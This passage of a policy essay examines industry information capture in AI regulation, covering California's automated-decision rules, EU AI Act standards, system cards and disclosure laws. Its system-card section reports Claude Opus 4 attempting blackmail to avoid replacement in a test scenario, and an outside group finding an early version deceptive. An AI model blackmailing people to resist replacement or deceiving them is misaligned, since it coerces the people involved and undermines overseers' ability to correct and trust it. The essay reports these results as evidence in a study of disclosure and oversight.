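| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | Simpler for businesses "at this time" |
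| Reports to the agency | Shortened versions of risk assessments | The number of assessments, the types of data and a sworn statement | Commenters wanted to spend less time and money |
| People who opt out | No duty to explain the alternative | The business must explain how it will decide their case | Commenters suggested it |

The agency also dropped behavioural advertising, which targets people by their online activity, and the term "artificial intelligence", though the rules still apply to AI that makes the covered decisions. It estimated that only 10 percent of businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to follow the provisions on automated decisions. Its estimate of the whole package's direct cost over ten years fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, but part of that drop came from correcting how it had counted the cost of cybersecurity audits rather than from concessions.

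A second round of comments ran until June 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a 141-page table of comments and replies, records critics' objections to the new definition. They warned that a business could escape the rules by adding a token human reviewer, and said that employers had already done this to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The agency replied that a reviewer must understand the tool's output, examine it and have the authority to change the decision. It also rejected requests from some business commenters to narrow the definition again. The software trade association BSA welcomed many of the changes in its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025) but asked for more. The agency made no further substantive changes, and the board adopted the rules in July. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech,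 Cyber Rules* (2025) reports complaints from both sides.

Much of this looks like Wagner's account of EPA. Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's director, said in 2024 that businesses and their representatives had supplied 90 percent of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions around the state. Board members also took the threat of litigation seriously enough to argue about it in public. One of them, Jennifer Urban, complained that the discussion amounted to saying "come and sue us, regardless of whether you have a claim".

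But there is little sign that anyone gave up because the material overwhelmed them. The unions and privacy groups understood the change to the definition, objected to it on precise grounds and lost. The arguments that seem to have mattered were short and concerned the agency's authority, the expense and what other states do. According to WSGR Data Advisor, staff had also offered the board a clear alternative, which would have covered tools that merely assist a human decision. Soltani and the board member who led the drafting, both seen as pro-consumer according to LAist, had left before the vote. Political pressure and a change of personnel explain the retreat at least as well as overload does.

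The retreat may also have been defensible. Under Carpenter's standard, a critic would have to show what the public interest required, and a narrow first rule that the agency says it may revisit does not obviously conflict with the public interest.

Information capture is more plausible in the details that few people discussed. The first draft required a business to record how its safeguards addressed each harm it had identified, and the final rule does not. The agency said the change would simplify matters for businesses and did not attribute it to any comment. A researcher could check the first-round comments to see who asked for such deletions and whether anyone opposed them. Brandie Nonnecke, a board member, worried that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded" if the agency left industry to define a risk assessment.

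### Does publicity protect AI rules?

Wagner expects less information capture in prominent rules, and AI attracts attention. Tran and colleagues set aside short comments, including 8,327 from individuals. As an example of a mass campaign, they give two nearly identical letters about copyright from people in the animation industry. Such letters show an agency that people care about an issue, but don't help it much to define a risk assessment. The researchers excluded duplicates partly because earlier work found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

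In California, publicity kept consumer groups and unions involved to the end, which is the protection Wagner has in mind. It also brought in a governor and legislators who sided with business. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs a technology and democracy group, observes in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* that the agency was attracting more lobbying as it became established. So publicity probably makes it harder for an industry to win by exhausting its opponents, but a well-connected industry can still win in other ways.

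A rule's topic also attracts publicity more readily than its individual clauses do. Newspapers covered the removal of the words "artificial intelligence", but the contents of a risk assessment, like the inspection schedule for a storage tank, are unlikely to make the news. A well-known AI rule can therefore still have obscure provisions that only the regulated companies follow closely.

### Cheaper writing and cheaper reading

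AI tools could change these incentives, because they make comments easier to write and read. In an early test, Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a proposed federal rule on refunds for delayed baggage, along with the comments on it, and asked for a final rule. Of roughly 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups. Every important change the model made favoured the airlines. Its draft gave them 18 hours to return a bag after a domestic flight, where the Department of Transportation had chosen 12, and counted those hours only from when the passenger reported the bag missing.

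Raso then supplied only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side. The draft moved back to 12 hours and came closer to the department's rule in other respects. He concludes that the model gave too much weight to the number of commenters and too little to the strength of their reasons. The test does not fully establish this, because removing 25 comments also removed a lot of text and some arguments. The result still suggests that repetition might influence a model, even though a model does not get tired. The model did better at summarising comments, which Raso thinks could save staff time and help them avoid overlooking a point.

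This evidence comes from one rule and a model that is now well out of date. Tran and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, to identify sources that simple rules could not classify. They kept only the half of its answers that it rated high-confidence, and 620 of the 623 they checked were correct. Agencies are also adopting AI, and the White House has directed them to report how they use it. But sorting comments is much easier than deciding which objections warrant changing the rule, and a court will hold the agency responsible for both.

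Cheaper drafting makes weaker arguments worth filing. If an argument costs a company $5,000 to write and the rule would cost it $10 million, the company breaks even at a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $50, it breaks even at 1 in 200,000. The agency can use AI to sort the extra arguments, but its staff must still decide whether each one is sound. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 ozone ruling, a court can suspend a rule because the agency missed an objection.

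Small groups could gain the most if AI makes technical comments cheaper to evaluate. A nonprofit that once spent a month's budget checking whether a technical objection was sound might now get a usable answer in an afternoon. That would reduce the cost that drives weaker participants out, provided the number of objections does not grow just as fast. However, AI cannot give these groups the information that companies keep private, which may be most of what they need when the rules concern AI.

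## Technical standards and evidence supplied by AI developers

Comment dockets leave out much of the technical material that shapes AI rules. Tran and colleagues could count what companies cited to federal agencies, but a company can also help write the technical standard that defines what a legal duty requires in practice, or publish the safety tests that officials rely on. Standards matter most in Europe, while developers' own test results matter wherever officials lack the access or staff to test a model themselves.

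### Standards with legal force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places broadly worded duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is one that such an organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough.

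CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. More than 1,000 experts contribute through its five working groups and the national standards bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). It is hard to find out how many of them work for AI companies. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the vast majority come from industry, whereas Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Both could be right, since a committee can include many kinds of organisation even if most of its members come from industry.

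Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, asked the European Commission in 2025 for the experts' affiliations. The Commission said it held no documents showing them. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In its reply, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and do not vote or draft. According to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the reply clarified several points, but others remain open.

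The main barrier to taking part is time. The work has gone on for five years, and the standards depend on one another, so anyone who wants to influence one has to understand several. A large developer can make this part of an engineer's job, but a charity has to raise the money for a salary. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, asks for public funding to close this gap.

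Even the finished text costs money. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells its edition of the first AI Act standard from €149.80. That price is trivial compared with the salary, but it keeps casual readers out. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a ruling in which the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. It also describes a later lawsuit by the international standards bodies, which depend on sales.

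Normally a working group writes a draft, and the national standards bodies vote and comment on it in a public enquiry run by CEN and CENELEC. The experts then deal with the comments, and the national bodies vote again. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut the two organisations adopted in October 2025, when the work was running late. A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry vote was positive, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard. A draft could therefore become the accepted way to comply without being revised to address a critic's sound objection. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say that the full working groups still see each draft before the enquiry.

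CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its AI. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other standards are further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May. In July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. The preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lists late standards as one reason compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

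### How JTC 21 compares with EPA's early talks

When AI developers supply technical standards and evidence, the process closely resembles Wagner's pre-proposal stage, in which an agency and the best-informed companies settle much of a rule before the public sees it.

| Step | US agency rule | JTC 21 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Agency staff write it, often after talks with industry | Committee experts write it while Commission officials observe |
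| Record of early work | The law mostly requires none | Projects are confidential |
| Comments | The agency must answer significant ones | On the fast track, they can wait for the next version |
| Approval | The agency issues the rule | CEN and CENELEC approve the text, then the Commission decides whether to cite it |
| Later challenge | A court can strike the rule down | Parliament or a member state can object to the citation |

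JTC 21 gives private parties a larger role than EPA did, because private experts draft the standards themselves. But overloading the committee with comments would achieve little, since it can publish a standard before answering them. The legal pressures that Wagner blames for overload are mostly missing. The remaining burden is following a long technical process in which some participants have far more staff than others. That burden can still exhaust participants, and Wagner's definition covers unintended capture. Evidence of such capture would have to include consumer groups or unions that gave up on a draft and a requirement that was weakened after they left. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, seems to have stayed involved in EN 18286. It contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

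The Commission's review of standards before citation is a safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the draft standards, and the Commission will reject a finished standard that falls short of the Act. However, it says it cannot interfere with technical content once a standard meets its legal objectives, and the two are hard to separate. How often a company must retest a system looks like a technical detail, as the yearly inspection of seals on chemical storage tanks did, but it may affect whether the standard meets those objectives.

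Industry has a strong case for its place on the committee. Smith points out that the EU asked for standards in areas where nobody had an established method. Many of the people who have built and tested large AI systems work for companies, and without them the committee might demand tests that no one can carry out. Rival companies can also challenge each other's self-serving arguments. Delay can hurt companies too, since they need to know what will satisfy their legal duties. A European think-tank employee suggested to researchers in 2024 that some companies might be holding up standards bodies on purpose. Smith attributes the delay to a big committee having to reach consensus on new problems, which probably accounts for most of it.

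### What an outsider can learn from a system card

Developers of the most capable models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) is a good example because it includes embarrassing results. It is about 120 pages long and covers harmful requests, deception and whether the models could help someone obtain a biological weapon, among other topics.

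In one test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. The model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic also reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had examined an early version of the model and advised against releasing that version because it deceived people so often. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem.

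An outsider with ordinary access to the released model could build and run a similar blackmail scenario. Nobody outside could repeat Apollo's work, because Anthropic never released the early version. The biological weapons research is harder still to check. In one trial, people helped by Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the task or the unprotected model, but readers have to trust its scoring.

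No US official had to read the card or respond to it. Journalists noticed the blackmail result almost at once, so the card's length did not hide its most striking finding. A small change in how a company scores a biology test would be much easier to miss. Reading every developer's cards would also take a lot of time. If a specialist needs two days to study one card, and ten developers each release four models a year, reading all the cards would take 80 working days annually, before any testing.

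### What the law makes developers supply

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of broadly capable models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it complete a standard form about each model, covering matters such as its design, training data and energy use. They give parts of the form to businesses that build on the model, and the rest to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. For the most powerful models, they must also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, with test results and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. They publish at most summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help to manage the risk.

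California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement. They must tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but lets companies redact trade secrets and security details.

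The EU's regulator can see more than the public can, while Californians can read a less detailed account that the developer has edited. Neither system requires developers to present their worst results first.

A report can contain too much information and also withhold some, and these problems need different remedies. If the decisive result is on page 97, the developer should move it to page one. If the developer left the result out or never ran the test, shortening the report will not help, and the law has to require the disclosure or the test.

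### Which problem do people see in AI policy?

The limited evidence points more to withholding than to overload. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, asking which kinds of industry influence mattered most. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Information management came up in nine and mostly meant withholding. Examples included how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 and how little companies reveal about their training data. Information overload came up in only one interview, where the example was the many industry comments on a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk.

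That count probably understates the kind of overload Wagner describes. Wei and colleagues defined overload as a flood of similar messages, which excludes discussions that are merely too technical to follow. One interviewee said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics than their critics. This fits Wagner's description, but the researchers classified it as agenda-setting and noted that it can push civil society groups aside. Counting such cases as overload would still leave withholding well ahead. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and the interviews predate most AI regulation. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

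*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. It identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification, in 16 percent of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Overload is not among the 27 mechanisms. The closest are companies setting standards through consortia or by dominating a market.

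News coverage is a poor place to look for overload, because reporters are more likely to write about a lawsuit or a minister's new job than about a long annex. The totals also depend on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection compiled by experts, but in only 3 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Two people read each article. They initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure whether the conduct reported in the articles changed any regulation. Their study is more useful for identifying what to investigate than for estimating how much capture exists.

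### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

If companies hold most of the evidence, requiring more of it before regulating can favour them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument against politicians and researchers who want strong proof of harm first. It cites Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier California AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". It also criticises an article by seventeen academics, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

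Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues add that companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since opponents in court could use the documents against them.

They answer by distinguishing rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers do it. Weak evidence may justify delaying a ban, they argue, but it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They list 15 such measures and reply to two objections. On the burden to developers, they say that paperwork costs much less than a ban would and that the largest developers have already promised to do some of it. On the concern that these rules could lead to stricter ones, they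 say that democracy is working as it should if the evidence later persuades legislators to go further.

The seventeen academics have moved somewhat closer to this position. In July 2025, with three others, they recommended that governments require more disclosure, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers. They still emphasized credible evidence, but warned that past industries had used calls for such evidence to justify inaction. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the first exchange suggested, and is mostly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

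Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has similar worries but reaches the opposite conclusion, that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general laws on matters such as fraud and negligence. He argues that regulators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology and that large companies will shape any special rules written for it. His approach would remove the rulemaking docket, and with it one opportunity for information capture. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and they need documents. If lawyers advise companies not to record dangers, relying on lawsuits could make the evidence worse.

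Casper and colleagues are right that requirements to produce evidence should come first, because a government cannot wait for evidence that only companies can produce and nobody requires them to produce. Wagner's work helps to identify a weakness in their plan. Nine of the 15 measures would have developers document something, but Casper and colleagues say little about who would read it all. They expect courts and the public to use the documents to compare companies, which is much easier if the documents are short and follow the same order.

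### Filters for AI evidence

A fixed template is the easiest improvement to make. The EU's form already lets officials compare models and spot missing information, which is hard when each company designs its own report. However, a company can fill in every box without disclosing much, and the risks may change faster than the form. A template should therefore require developers to explain any test they dropped or changed since their last model.

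Regulators could also require a two-page summary that begins with the unfavorable findings. Companies would have an interest in deciding which findings count as unfavorable, so the regulator should define the term. The definition could include any result beyond the developer's own safety limit and any outside tester's advice against release. Under such a rule, the Claude Opus 4 card would have opened with Apollo's warning. A company could still produce a more favorable summary by testing less. Requiring it to list the important tests it did not run would reduce that temptation but not remove it.

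Someone still has to check the summary against the full report. Paid outside reviewers could do this for groups that have no specialist, much as Wagner proposed for obscure environmental rules. Wei and colleagues warn that AI auditors may depend on the companies they assess or come to share those companies' outlook. The money should therefore come from the government or a levy on the whole industry, and the company should not choose its reviewer. In Europe, the same money could pay for consumer and union experts to stay in JTC 21 until a draft is finished.

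None of this helps much with evidence that a company keeps to itself. To get that evidence, officials need to test models directly, including versions that the public never sees. The most ambitious current proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

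Evaluators inside a company could ask for failed tests as well as published ones, and see an early version while there was still time to change it. But they would work alongside the company's staff every day, and might adopt the company's view of what is normal or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would help, as would giving them the right to publish their main findings without the company's approval. Without that right, the government would know more, but everyone else would still depend on the system card.
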